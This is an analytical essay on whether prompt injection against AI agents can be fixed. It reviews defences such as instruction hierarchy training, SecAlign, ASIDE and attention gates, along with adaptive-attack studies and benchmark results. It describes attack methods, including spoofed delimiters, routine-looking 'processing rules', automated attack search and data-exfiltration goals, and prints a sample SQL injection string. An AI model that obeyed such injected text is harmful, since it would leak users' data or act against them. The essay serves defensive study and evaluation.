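A structural risk can still be managed. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) compares prompt injection to online scams and says it is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", but the company expects to keep reducing the risk in practice. In OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), the security engineers Thomas Shadwell and Adrian Spânu give the example of a customer-service worker who can issue refunds. Some customers will lie to the worker, so the employer's software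 limits how much any customer can receive.

The Decoder, a news site that covers AI, objects that comparisons of this kind shift responsibility onto users, because people can learn to recognise scams but only OpenAI can fix its agent. This is a fair point about who should do the work, but it doesn't weaken the case for a refund limit, which caps the loss whether the customer has fooled a person or a model.

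Whether a risk is acceptable is a separate judgement that depends on the use and the standard of comparison. David C says that if a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use for a language model. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) uses human performance as its standard. In auto mode, an automated check reviews the actions of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, so the user does not have to approve each one. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, the testers caught a planted dangerous command 13.6 per cent of the time, while auto mode blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

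Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but notes that it missed 11 per cent. He argues that in application security even 99 per cent is a failing grade, because an attacker will look for the remaining 1 per cent. He and Anthropic may therefore disagree about whether the result is good enough, even if they accept the same figures. The planted commands tested the detection of dangerous actions in general, so the experiment does not measure resistance to prompt injection.

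An incidental weakness may still be hard to fix. Freestone believes companies can govern their agents, but he expects security to take years to catch up with adoption. He cites research by the firm Orchid Security, which found that identity systems are designed for people who sign in, work for a session and log out. An agent may run unattended for hours and chain actions across several services. To control it, a company has to check each action as it happens, and many companies would have to build or buy tools to do that.

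### Who holds which position

David C, writing for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), makes the model claim and concludes that organisations must manage a risk they cannot eliminate. The NCSC also gives weight to permissions. Its New Zealand counterpart, NCSC-NZ, lists it among the six agencies that wrote the joint guidance. GovCIO Media's *What New Guidance Says For Securing Agentic AI Systems* quotes that guidance as saying that agents' privileges "directly determine the level of risk they can introduce".

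Willison also accepts the model claim, but his advice to keep the three parts of the lethal trifecta apart rests on the combination claim.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) defend the task claim most clearly, in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*. They argue informally that no fixed policy can stop every attack that misrepresents the circumstances of a request without also blocking some legitimate requests. Shadwell and Spânu at OpenAI take a position close to this. They treat prompt injection as a form of social engineering, which means manipulating people into unsafe acts, so they expect some attacks to succeed and concentrate on limiting the damage.

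Anthropic's Claude Code team comes closest to saying that the problem is fixable in practice. Willison quotes team member Cat Wu as saying the team had "pretty much mitigated every attack". He also quotes another member, Thariq Shihipar, as suggesting the title "defeating the lethal trifecta" for the auto mode announcement. The announcement itself is more cautious and says that auto mode "does not eliminate risk".

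Others blame permissions. Freestone, an executive at the security vendor Kiteworks, writes that agents are "not inherently ungovernable" and recommends least privilege. Moshe Siman Tov Bustan of Ox Security, another vendor, blames both permissions and how easily the model is manipulated. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path*, he says the agent "already has the permissions it needs" and attackers only have to persuade it to use them.

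## Whether models can separate instructions from data

Broken into steps, the argument for the model claim in David C's post for the NCSC is:

1. A system that carries out instructions is safe from injected ones only if something in it enforces a boundary between instructions and data.
2. A language model receives both as one sequence of tokens and does the same thing with all of it, which is to predict the next token.
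3. Training the model to favour its user's instructions, or marking the data for it, makes obedience to the data less likely but enforces nothing.
4. Developers can therefore reduce the risk of prompt injection but cannot remove it.

He concludes that there is "a good chance" prompt injection will never be properly mitigated the way SQL injection has been.

The same argument explains why he calls a model an "inherently confusable deputy". Hardy's remedy suited the Tymshare compiler because the compiler wrote the customer's output and its own statistics in separate steps, and each step could use a different capability. When a model requests a competitor's contract, it generates the request from everything in its context at once. The request does not show whether the buyer's words or the supplier's caused it, so the application cannot tell whose authority should apply.

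### A database query and a prompt

Suppose the manufacturer's website lets a supplier look up its own quotation by typing its company name. A careless program pastes the name straight into a database command:

`SELECT price FROM quotes WHERE supplier = '[typed text]'`

A visitor types `x' OR 'a'='a`. The quotation mark after the x ends the name early, and the database reads the rest as part of the command. The condition now matches rows where the supplier is x or a equals a. Since a always equals a, the visitor gets every supplier's price.

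With a parameterised query, the program first sends the command with a gap in it:

`SELECT price FROM quotes WHERE supplier = ?`

The database turns this command into a fixed plan before it receives anything from the visitor. The plan is to compare one column with one value and return the matching prices. The visitor's text then arrives separately, and the database looks for a company literally named `x' OR 'a'='a`. There isn't one, so it returns nothing.

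This works partly because SQL has an exact grammar. Summers, Mohammed and Wu point out in *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (2025) that syntactic fixes are enough for SQL because a well-defined parser processes it, whereas prompts have no such parser. The approach also works because the database never has to process the meaning of what the visitor typed.

A developer can try something similar in a prompt by putting the supplier's email between two markers and adding a note that everything between them is data. But the model receives the note, the markers and the email as one sequence of tokens. An attacker can put a copy of the closing marker in the email so that the text after it appears to be outside the markers. Software can delete such copies, but nothing in the model's computation prevents the enclosed text from affecting which tool the model requests. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey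 of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) calls delimiters and role labels useful practice but says they "do not create a hard security boundary".

When a model summarises an email, the developer cannot simply stop the email's text from influencing the model, because the model has to read the text to summarise it.

### Training models to respect the markers

The earliest defences kept the standard model and tried to make the markers more effective. Microsoft's approach, spotlighting, changes only the input text. It can place delimiters around outside content, and it can also put a special character between all the words to mark the whole passage. David C cites Microsoft's finding that marking data this way makes injection harder.

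Wallace and colleagues introduced instruction hierarchy training in 2024. It ranks the sources of text, with the operator above the user and the user above tool results, and changes the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) by training it on examples in which these sources conflict. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) reports that Wallace and colleagues showed this improved resistance to instructions from less trusted sources. The model still relies on tags in the token sequence to identify each passage's rank.

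*SecAlign* (2024) used preference training to teach models to ignore instructions injected into data. Each training example contains a user's instruction, data with an injected instruction, and two responses, one answering the user and the other answering the injection. Training raises the probability of the first response relative to the second. No person has to judge the responses because the security policy determines which is correct. *May I have your Attention?* (2025) reports that SecAlign also uses reserved delimiters and a filter that removes them from untrusted text. In early tests, SecAlign cut the success rate of both handwritten and computer-optimised attacks to almost zero, though later adaptive attacks often beat it.

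Those results don't show what the model has learned. Ideally it would learn to obey text only from trusted sources, but some other habit might produce the same answers on the training examples. *Heads of Security* (Shilov, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports signs of such a habit in a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B trained with an improved form of SecAlign. On school mathematics problems in which all the text was trusted, the model solved 92.2 per cent without a worked example in the prompt, but 2.0 per cent with one. The original model solved 93.7 per cent with one worked example.

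The researchers inspected the model's outputs in tests of this kind and found that it often answered one of the worked examples instead of the final question. They attribute this to training on a narrow set of single-turn examples and think more varied data might correct it. The case still supports the NCSC's third premise, because the tendency produced by training did not hold when the format changed.

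Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, looked inside models for the boundary between instructions and data. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in tags for different roles, such as user or tool output. They then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the tag from the model's internal state. Because the passages were identical, the probe could learn only how the tags changed that state.

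They next put real user messages inside tool tags. Across four open models, the probe still assigned a probability of 76 to 88 per cent that the messages came from the user. If the tags governed how the model represents text, the probe should have classified them as tool output. Writing that sounded like a user's had nearly the same internal effect as a user tag, and style had the stronger effect when it conflicted with the tag.

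Attacks also succeeded more often when the model confused their commands with user text. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out a file, the success rate was 2 per cent for the commands that registered least like user text and 70 per cent for those that registered most like it. Ye and colleagues conclude that models resist injections mainly by recognising familiar attacks, not by tracking where text came from. They probed only models of moderate size, so the largest commercial models may track the source of text better.

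### Building the source into the model

Some newer designs give the model a label for each token's source, separate from the text itself. The application can add these labels because it already knows whether a passage came from the operator, the user or a tool. An attacker who controls only the words of an email cannot change them.

A model first turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. In a standard model, the word "send" has the same embedding whether the buyer or a stranger wrote it. In *ASIDE*, Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) changed this by rotating the embeddings of data tokens. Their method takes the numbers in pairs and rotates each pair by 90 degrees, so (3, 1) becomes (−1, 3). They then trained several models of 7 to 13 billion parameters on ordinary instructions, without any examples of attacks.

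Separation was measured by placing an unrelated instruction in either the instruction part or the data part of a prompt. A model scored well if it followed the instruction in the first case and ignored it in the second. Models trained with ASIDE scored 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points higher than the same models trained with delimiters. On one benchmark of indirect injections, ASIDE reduced the average attack success rate from 14.7 to 4.9 per cent.

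The results for one model, Llama 3.1 8B, bear directly on the NCSC's argument. With ASIDE, a simple classifier could tell instruction tokens from data tokens with 100 per cent accuracy from the first layer onward. Yet on another injection benchmark, 41.3 per cent of attacks on the ASIDE version still succeeded, compared with 43.3 per cent on the version with delimiters. The model often followed injected instructions even though it had clear information about which text was data. Training that included attacks might have taught it to use that information better.

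Later designs give the label more influence. *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations* (2025) describes a design that supplies the label at every layer of the model instead of only at the input. The paper reports that this made models of 3 to 8 billion parameters 1.6 to 9.2 times more robust to attacks that use a model's own gradients to search for effective text.

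Two designs from 2026 change attention, the process by which a model weights each earlier token and draws information from it in proportion. In a standard model, these weights depend on the tokens' content and positions, with no separate term for who wrote them. One of the designs, from Zhang, Huang and Gu's *Origin Is All You Need* (2026), adds such a term. The application numbers each token by origin, from 0 for the operator's instructions to 3 for outside content, and the model learns an adjustment for each pair of origins. The strongest penalty applies when the model attends to outside content while writing its own output. Zhang and colleagues report near-zero attack success on four datasets and say the defence also holds against attackers who can see the model's parameters.

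Shilov and colleagues instead let each part of the attention mechanism learn its own adjustment. Llama 3.3 70B has 5,120 attention heads, each of which calculates its own set of weights. Their design, called Heads of Security, gives every head a set of gates, one for each combination of trust levels. If a head gives token *j* a score *s*ⱼ and the gate for that token's source is *g*ⱼ, a number between 0 and 1, the token's weight is

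*w*ⱼ = *g*ⱼ exp(*s*ⱼ) / Σₖ *g*ₖ exp(*s*ₖ)

The sum in the denominator runs over all the tokens the head can attend to. Suppose the head can attend to two tokens, one from the user and one from an email, and gives them equal scores. Without gates, each gets half the attention weight. If the gate is 1 for the user's token and 0.1 for the email's, the attention weights become about 0.91 and 0.09. Other heads can leave their gates open, so the model can still read the email. Training adjusts only the gates, 46,080 numbers in all, and keeps the model's original parameters fixed.

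In tests with OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, the most effective of several trained attackers succeeded 10 per cent of the time against the gates and 85 per cent of the time against SecAlign training. The gates also largely avoided SecAlign's trouble with worked examples. ASIDE did much worse as an agent defence, because versions of the model that used it could hardly make a working tool call.

The gates also made the models worse at some tasks. On AgentDyn, one of the four agent benchmarks, the share of tasks that Llama completed with no attack present fell from 33.7 to 18.3 per cent. The other three benchmarks showed little or no such loss. In another test, GPT-OSS-20B had to summarise emails and flag any injected instructions. It flagged 11.0 per cent of the injections without the gates and 3.1 per cent with them. A model that attends less to hostile text may also be less able to report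 it.

### What follows from a missing boundary

The NCSC's first premise is that a system without an enforced boundary is not safe. This is true if "safe" means guaranteed to resist every attack, but a system can lack that guarantee and still be very hard to attack. This distinction is a problem for two papers from 2026 that try to prove that prompt injection is unavoidable.

In *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, Bhattarai and Vu (2026) argue that if a system decides what counts as a command purely from the text it receives, an attacker can always write something it will treat as a command "with non-zero probability". This condition is weak because a standard language model assigns some probability to every possible next token, so even a one-in-a-trillion chance of obeying would satisfy it. Bhattarai and Vu claim that training alone cannot provide a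 guarantee, and they say they are not predicting that every deployment will be compromised.

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, make a stronger claim, that perfect prevention is impossible in models that process trusted and untrusted text together. Their proof has three parts:

- Someone who sees only the model's internal representation of a piece of text, and who knows that trusted and untrusted text are equally common, will misjudge its source at least ½(1 − *D*) of the time. *D* measures how different the two kinds of representation are, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they never overlap. If *D* is 0.9, for example, the lowest possible error rate is 5 per cent.
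- Untrusted text affects the parts of the model that decide on actions, because attention draws on all the text.
- Training covers a finite number of examples, while an attacker can phrase the same content in an unlimited number of ways.

The first part of the proof is sound for single tokens, since a word like "the" has the same embedding whoever writes it. But a model interprets words in context, and Pant and colleagues assume, but don't show, that the representations overlap there too. In the third part, they show only that training cannot guarantee how a model will respond to wordings it has never seen. They then count the lack of a guarantee as a failure, although a model could respond correctly to every new wording even if no one could confirm that in advance.

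The paper's conclusion also goes beyond what its theorem proves. The security property in the theorem requires a model to choose the same actions whenever two inputs mean the same thing. A model that obeyed every injected command, however it was phrased, would have this property, while one that refused every injected command but responded inconsistently to harmless requests would not. The theorem is therefore about consistency and does not establish that some injection must succeed. In the paper's own small experiment, two models refused all five injected requests. Five familiar attacks are too few to show that a model is secure, but the result is consistent with a model resisting attacks even without a guarantee of security.

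The lack of a guarantee still matters because attackers will look for the cases a defence misses, as Willison argued about auto mode. Bhattarai and Vu say this turns security into a problem of "exploit discovery". How hard exploits are to find depends on the model and the attacker, and we can only determine this by measuring it.

### Current architecture or language in general

The NCSC's second premise is accurate for standard models, but it doesn't necessarily hold for every system that processes language. Pant and colleagues exempt three kinds of system from their theorem: those that encode trusted and untrusted text separately and join them through a restricted interface, those that block attention between certain kinds of text, and those in which a program outside the model authorises actions.

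Experiments also suggest that the confusion inside models can be reduced. When Shilov and colleagues applied Ye and colleagues' probes to GPT-OSS-20B, they found that the model represented tool outputs much more accurately with the gates, and that injected commands registered less like user text. If the confusion came from language itself, changing the attention weights should not have reduced it.

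However, these designs do not yet enforce a boundary. The attacker cannot forge the label, but the model learns from examples how much the label should count. In Heads of Security, each gate lies strictly between 0 and 1, so untrusted text always has some influence. An attack with full access to the weights succeeded on half the test cases, though it needed about three times as much computing power as against the unprotected model.

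Closing every gate completely would remove the email's influence, but it would also stop the model from reading the email. Restricted interfaces involve a similar trade-off. An assistant that passes on only the prices from a quotation blocks any sentence an attacker wrote, but one that passes on a prose summary might repeat the attacker's instruction. The less a system needs from a stranger's text, the easier the boundary is to enforce. This trade-off would apply to any system that acts on the meaning of free text, whatever its architecture.

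Even a perfect label would also not show what the user wants done with the labelled text. Shilov and colleagues give the example of an agent installing a software package, which may have to follow instructions from an outside source. They describe separation as one part of a broader defence and "not an end-to-end defense".

The NCSC's conclusion is therefore better supported than its second premise. A developer can now tell a model where every word came from, but none of these designs guarantees that the model can use the content of an outsider's message without the message steering its actions.

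### The argument from Rice's theorem

Some people in the security industry make the more sweeping argument that mathematics rules out complete detection of prompt injection. They rely on Henry Gordon Rice's 1953 theorem that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

The theorem applies to agents if we treat an email as a program that the agent runs. Suppose a detector could always tell whether an email would make an agent leak the company's contracts. Someone could take any program and write an email telling the agent to run it and to send out the contracts when it finishes. An agent that obeys would leak the contracts only if the program finishes. The detector's answer would therefore reveal whether the program ever finishes, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general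 method can determine that.

The reasoning holds for an agent that can run any program for an unlimited time. Real agents have limited memory, and a company can stop them after an hour. Within such limits, the company could in principle run a copy of the agent in isolation and see what it does. The theorem also rules out only a detector that always gives an answer, never misses an injection and never flags legitimate input. A filter that blocked every outside email would catch every injection in those emails, but it would also block all the legitimate ones.

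A better reason to doubt detection is that attackers can reword an attack endlessly, which is why David C warns against filters that look for known bad phrases. The text may also lack the information a detector needs. "Send the steel contract to this address" is a normal request from the buyer and an attack from a stranger. Bhattarai and Vu note that authorisation depends on the agent's setting and isn't a property of the text.

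Even if perfect detection is impossible, a company can limit what the agent does. Memory corruption poses a similar problem. No algorithm can decide for every program whether it will ever write outside its reserved memory, but many languages check each write as it happens. An application can likewise compare the recipient of each email with a list of approved addresses. This check doesn't depend on why the model chose that recipient or whether an injection was involved.

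Bhattarai and Vu propose a gate of this kind, in which ordinary code allows or denies each action. If the code is correct and every action passes through it, no text can make the agent carry out a denied action. They accept that the gate cannot prevent harm done through permitted actions. An email to an approved supplier, for example, could still contain a competitor's prices.

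## Measured attack success rates and what they prove

Neither training nor origin labels guarantee that a model will resist injected instructions, so the size of the risk depends on how often attacks work. Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. This rate depends heavily on what the test lets the attacker do. Some tests replay a fixed set of prewritten attacks, often written against older models. Others use adaptive attacks, which the attacker revises against the defence being tested until one succeeds.

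### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) showed how much results can differ between the two kinds of test. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 defences. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but the team's attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the 12.

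| Kind of defence | Defence | Adaptive attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | above 95% for both |
| | RPO | 98% |
| Training on attacks | StruQ | every case tested |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| Separate detectors | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | above 90% for each |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Secret checks | Data Sentinel | every case tested |
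| | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the design |

RPO and Circuit Breakers mainly target jailbreaks, in which users try to get harmful content out of a model. The other ten apply to prompt injection. MetaSecAlign is an improved version of SecAlign, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text to remind the model of it. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the incoming text, and treats failure to repeat the word as a sign that the text contains instructions. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the agent makes the same tool call again, the call probably came from something it read.

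On a fixed set of attacks from AgentDojo, a public test bed of everyday agent tasks, the attack success rate against two defences, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, was as low as 1 per cent. The researchers then ran an automated search, in which a program tried candidate texts, scored them, kept the best and had a language model write variations on them. This raised the success rate above 95 per cent against both defences. Against MetaSecAlign, the rate rose from 2 to 96 per cent.

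The team also held a contest with more than 500 participants. On a subset of the scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69 per cent of the time, while the contestants collectively found a successful attack for every one.

Many of the winning texts did not look like attacks. One presented the attacker's steps as a routine check the agent had to complete before doing the user's task, like the false supplier's "processing rule" in the purchasing example. A detector strict enough to catch such texts would also block many ordinary business messages.

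The search could revise its text many times, so 96 per cent is closer to the share of scenarios it eventually broke. None of these rates is the chance that a single hostile email works. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers large computing budgets and state that they were not studying how hard each defence is to break. Their results refute the near-zero claims but don't estimate how often a company's agent would be hijacked. An earlier study by Zhan, Fang and colleagues, *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, found a similar result for eight agent defences, each of which failed more than half the time.

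Nasr and colleagues also conclude that an experiment can show that a defence is broken, but a failed attack does not show that the defence is secure.

### Later tests

The largest public test since then is a contest that the security firm Gray Swan ran with AI companies and the British and American governments' AI testing bodies. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attack attempts on 13 models across 41 scenarios. In one scenario, attackers had to use a spoofed marketing email to make an assistant mark an urgent message about a contract deadline as read. In most scenarios, the attack also had to leave no sign of itself in the agent's final reply.

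The contestants succeeded 8,648 times, or in about 3 per cent of attempts. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates are far lower than those of Nasr and colleagues, partly because they include every attempt, even first drafts that contestants later improved.

Unlike most real attackers, contestants could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which tool call they had to cause. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their results an upper bound on vulnerability within a single turn. That claim is slightly too strong, because the contestants varied in skill, and an expert's success rate could be well above the average.

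Small open models are much easier to hijack than the leading commercial ones. In *Your Agent is More Brittle Than You Think*, Zhu, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested nine small open models (4 to 32 billion parameters) on simulated banking tasks. Attackers hijacked the undefended models in 82 to 100 per cent of cases. Adding a defence called Prompt Sandwiching to the most resistant model raised its hijack rate by about one percentage point. A company that runs a small model on its own machines therefore cannot rely on results from leading commercial models to judge its risk.

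Better training can help small models, though. The Waterloo, Zhejiang and KTH researchers behind the earlier retraining experiment also tested their improved method on AgentDojo. According to Help Net Security, off-the-shelf attacks succeeded less than 0.5 per cent of the time on average. Adaptive attacks on known weak spots succeeded up to 10 per cent of the time, still far below the rates above 90 per cent that Nasr and colleagues usually reached.

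The same researchers show why an attack success rate can mislead on its own. Under one attack, the detector PromptGuard blocked slightly more injections than their method did, but the agent finished the user's task only 16 per cent of the time because PromptGuard discards any document it flags, including data the agent needs. Their own retrained model did no worse on tasks without an attack, completing 65 per cent of them compared with 62 per cent before retraining.

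### The Trajectory Labs test

The result that best supports the view that engineers can fix the problem comes from a test that Anthropic commissioned from an outside firm, Trajectory Labs. According to Anthropic, the firm tested the versions of Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, available on 17 July 2026. It used 72 indirect injection scenarios that Anthropic had not seen and ran each one ten times. In real use, a successful attack would have caused irreversible harm, such as a leak of sensitive data or financial fraud.

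Anthropic gives the number of attempts as 720 and reports that three of its models, Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, resisted all of them when auto mode was on. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 5.83 per cent of attempts succeeded with Codex's automatic reviewer on, and 19.03 per cent succeeded with full access and no reviewer.

Anthropic's wording doesn't make clear whether the three Claude models faced 720 attempts each or in total, but the figures suggest 720 each. Seventy-two scenarios run ten times make 720, and the two Codex figures correspond to 42 and 137 successes out of 720. With safeguards off, attacks on the Claude models succeeded 0.09 per cent of the time on average. No whole number of successes out of 720 gives that rate, but 2 out of 2,160 does, so Auto mode probably faced 2,160 attempts in all.

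The 0.09 per cent success rate also limits what the test can show about auto mode. If only about two of 2,160 attacks worked on the unguarded models, auto mode had almost nothing left to stop. The low rate is mostly due to the models themselves. In some ways this is stronger evidence that the risk is fixable, since a company would not depend on one product's safeguards.

The attacks had been tuned against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and were not revised against the models in the test, so they were not adaptive in the sense of Nasr and colleagues. This does not seem to have favoured Claude in the comparison with Codex, because attacks tuned on one Claude model would, if anything, be expected to work better on other Claude models. But the zero result shows resistance to a fixed set of unfamiliar attacks, not to an attacker who studies auto mode and keeps trying. Anthropic adds that the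 test left out the browser safeguards each company builds into its products, and that OpenAI had since released a new version of its reviewer.

In a separate test, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions to see whether auto mode's classifier, the model that reviews proposed actions, would catch them. The classifier missed 12 per cent of the attacks at first and 7 per cent after Anthropic strengthened it. Apollo designed these cases to find the classifier's failures, so the 7 per cent figure does not measure its miss rate in ordinary use.

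Willison responded to the zero result by asking for more independent confirmation. He could not see how auto mode would stop an attack in which ordinary-looking set-up instructions lead the agent to install malicious software. Later that month, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack on Opus 5 in auto mode that he said worked up to 80 per cent of the time (Willison, 2026, *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*). Willison first presented it as a challenge to Anthropic's claims about prompt injection, but then accepted a reader's objection that the model had not followed any malicious instruction from the website. The attack therefore does not contradict the zero result, but it shows that a safeguard can do very well against injected instructions and still let an outsider take control in another way.

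### System cards

AI companies also publish injection results in system cards, which describe a new model and the tests it went through. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the July 2026 card for Opus 5, which includes results from a Gray Swan benchmark. An attacker had a 0.2 per cent chance of success in one attempt and 2.0 per cent within 15. For Opus 5's predecessor, Opus 4.8, the figures were 0.5 and 5.5 per cent. Within 15 attempts, the rate was 16.5 per cent for Meta's Muse Spark, the best model from another company, and 20.0 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, almost the same as for GPT-5.5.

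The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) reports that the benchmark contains 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios. It also reports that in Anthropic's browser test, attacks succeeded 3.70 per cent of the time without safeguards, and none succeeded in 129 scenarios with safeguards.

Anthropic also tests its models against adaptive attackers. The consultancy Digital Applied (2026), summarising the June card for Fable 5, reports that these attacks succeeded 0.41 per cent of the time on coding tasks, down from 2.09 per cent for Opus 4.8. The test allows 200 attempts per scenario. The result weakens the objection that low rates come only from fixed test sets, although Anthropic ran the test on its own model.

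OpenAI's most recent figures are for GPT-6 Sol. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports scores of 99.99 per cent against direct injections and 97.13 per cent against indirect ones. That is a failure rate of almost 3 per cent against indirect injections, the kind that matters most to a workplace agent.

That 3 per cent is not comparable with Anthropic's 0.2 per cent. VentureBeat compared the cards current in spring 2026 and found that Anthropic reported attack success rates after repeated attempts and in several settings, while OpenAI gave a single score for known attacks on connectors. Google had published no prompt injection figures.

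Figures for one model can differ just as widely. Attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0.5 per cent of attempts in the Gray Swan contest. On another Gray Swan benchmark, strong attacks succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time on the first attempt and 63 per cent of the time within 100 attempts, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. But WorkOS, a vendor of sign-in software, reports that in Anthropic's own browser test, an adaptive attacker with 100 attempts in each environment had a success rate of 1 per cent.

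Attack success also depends on the setting. VentureBeat reports that no attacks succeeded against Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, on coding tasks. When the agent worked by looking at a screen and clicking, attacks succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time on the first attempt and 78.6 per cent within 200 attempts. Safeguards reduced the latter figure to 57.1 per cent. An office assistant that clicks through web pages may therefore be far easier to hijack than the same model writing code.

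### FrontierBreach

PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* is closer to office work than most of these tests. PromptArmor took tasks from GDPval, a benchmark of professional work, and added attacks based on ones its researchers had found in real products. An agent might have to analyse a bond portfolio, for example, while hidden text tries to make it leak data or install ransomware. As of November 2026, the leaderboard included these results, each with a 95 per cent confidence interval:

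| Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% ± 2.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% ± 3.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% ± 4.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 10.0% ± 4.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% ± 6.7 |
| Grok 4.7 | 33.3% ± 6.7 |
| Grok 4.5 | 91.4% ± 4.0 |

PromptArmor sells security services, so it gains if companies believe that agents are easy to attack. It also advertises the benchmark as having the highest success rates against leading models. Anthropic, which commissioned its own test, gains if companies believe the opposite. These interests don't make either result wrong, but each company chose the attacks and conditions for its own test.

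Two models appear in all three sets of results:

| Test | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory Labs, with automatic review | 0% | 5.83% |
| Gray Swan, within 15 attempts | 2.0% | 20.0% |
| FrontierBreach | 10.0% | 33.3% |

Opus 5 did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in every test, which is good evidence that it is harder to hijack. But the attack success rates vary widely between tests. A buyer who saw only the first row might conclude that prompt injection was no longer a problem for Opus 5, while one who saw only the last would expect a tenth of attacks to work. The tests differ in tasks, attacks, safeguards and the amount of reasoning each model could do, so we can't tell from these figures which difference matters most.

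FrontierBreach also contains evidence for the fixable view. The attack success rate fell from 91.4 per cent for Grok 4.5 to 33.3 per cent for Grok 4.7, which comes from the same company. A fall that large on the same benchmark suggests that much of Grok 4.5's weakness was avoidable. But the attacks still succeeded at least occasionally against every model on the list.

### What zero successes can show

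A test with no successes does not establish a success rate of zero. The usual way to express the uncertainty is to ask how high the true rate *p* could be before a run of *n* failures became surprising. If the attempts are independent, the probability that all of them fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives the 95 per cent upper bound:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

For 720 attempts, the bound is 0.42 per cent. If the true rate were any higher, a run of 720 failures would happen less than one time in 20.

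But the Trajectory Labs attempts were not independent, since the firm ran each of 72 scenarios ten times. A model that recognises a particular trick on the first run will probably recognise it on the next nine. In the extreme case, all ten runs of a scenario always come out the same way, so the test contains only 72 independent results and the upper bound rises to 4.1 per cent, about ten times as high.

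The truth probably lies somewhere between. Statisticians often estimate how many independent results a repeated test is worth by dividing the number of attempts by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of runs per scenario and *ρ* is the correlation between runs of the same scenario. This test can't provide an estimate of *ρ* because every result was the same, but if *ρ* were 0.5, the 720 attempts would be worth about 131 independent ones, and the bound would be roughly 2.3 per cent.

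Pooling the three Claude models gives 2,160 attempts and an upper bound of 0.14 per cent, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because all three were tested on the same 72 scenarios.

The same caution applies to FrontierBreach. Its intervals are about as wide as you would expect from 200 independent runs per model. If PromptArmor ran fewer tasks five times each, as the label "k=5" on the leaderboard suggests, the real uncertainty could be greater, and the order of the top few models could easily change.

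All these calculations also treat the test scenarios as a random sample of the attacks an agent will face, but attackers do not choose at random. The 2 per cent rate for MetaSecAlign on AgentDojo may have been accurate for the attacks tested, but it did not help anyone predict the 96 per cent rate that followed. A larger fixed test would have narrowed the interval around 2 per cent without moving it closer to 96 per cent.

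### Repeated attempts

A small success rate can produce a large risk if attackers try often enough. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At a success rate of 0.1 per cent, 1,000 hostile emails to the purchasing assistant would have a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
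|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |

Real attempts do not follow this table exactly. The Decoder reports a success rate of 4.7 per cent for a single attempt against Opus 4.5. If attempts were independent, the rate would rise to 38 per cent within ten attempts and 99 per cent within 100, but the measured figures were 33.6 and 63 per cent. One reason is that some scenarios are much harder to break than others, so further attempts achieve less once the easy ones have been broken.

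An average attack success rate of 0.1 per cent could mean that every company's assistant fails once in 1,000 attempts, or that one assistant in 1,000 fails every time and the others never do. In the second case, an attacker who sent 1,000 emails to one randomly chosen company would almost certainly get nothing, but one who sent a single email to each of 1,000 companies could expect to find the vulnerable assistant.

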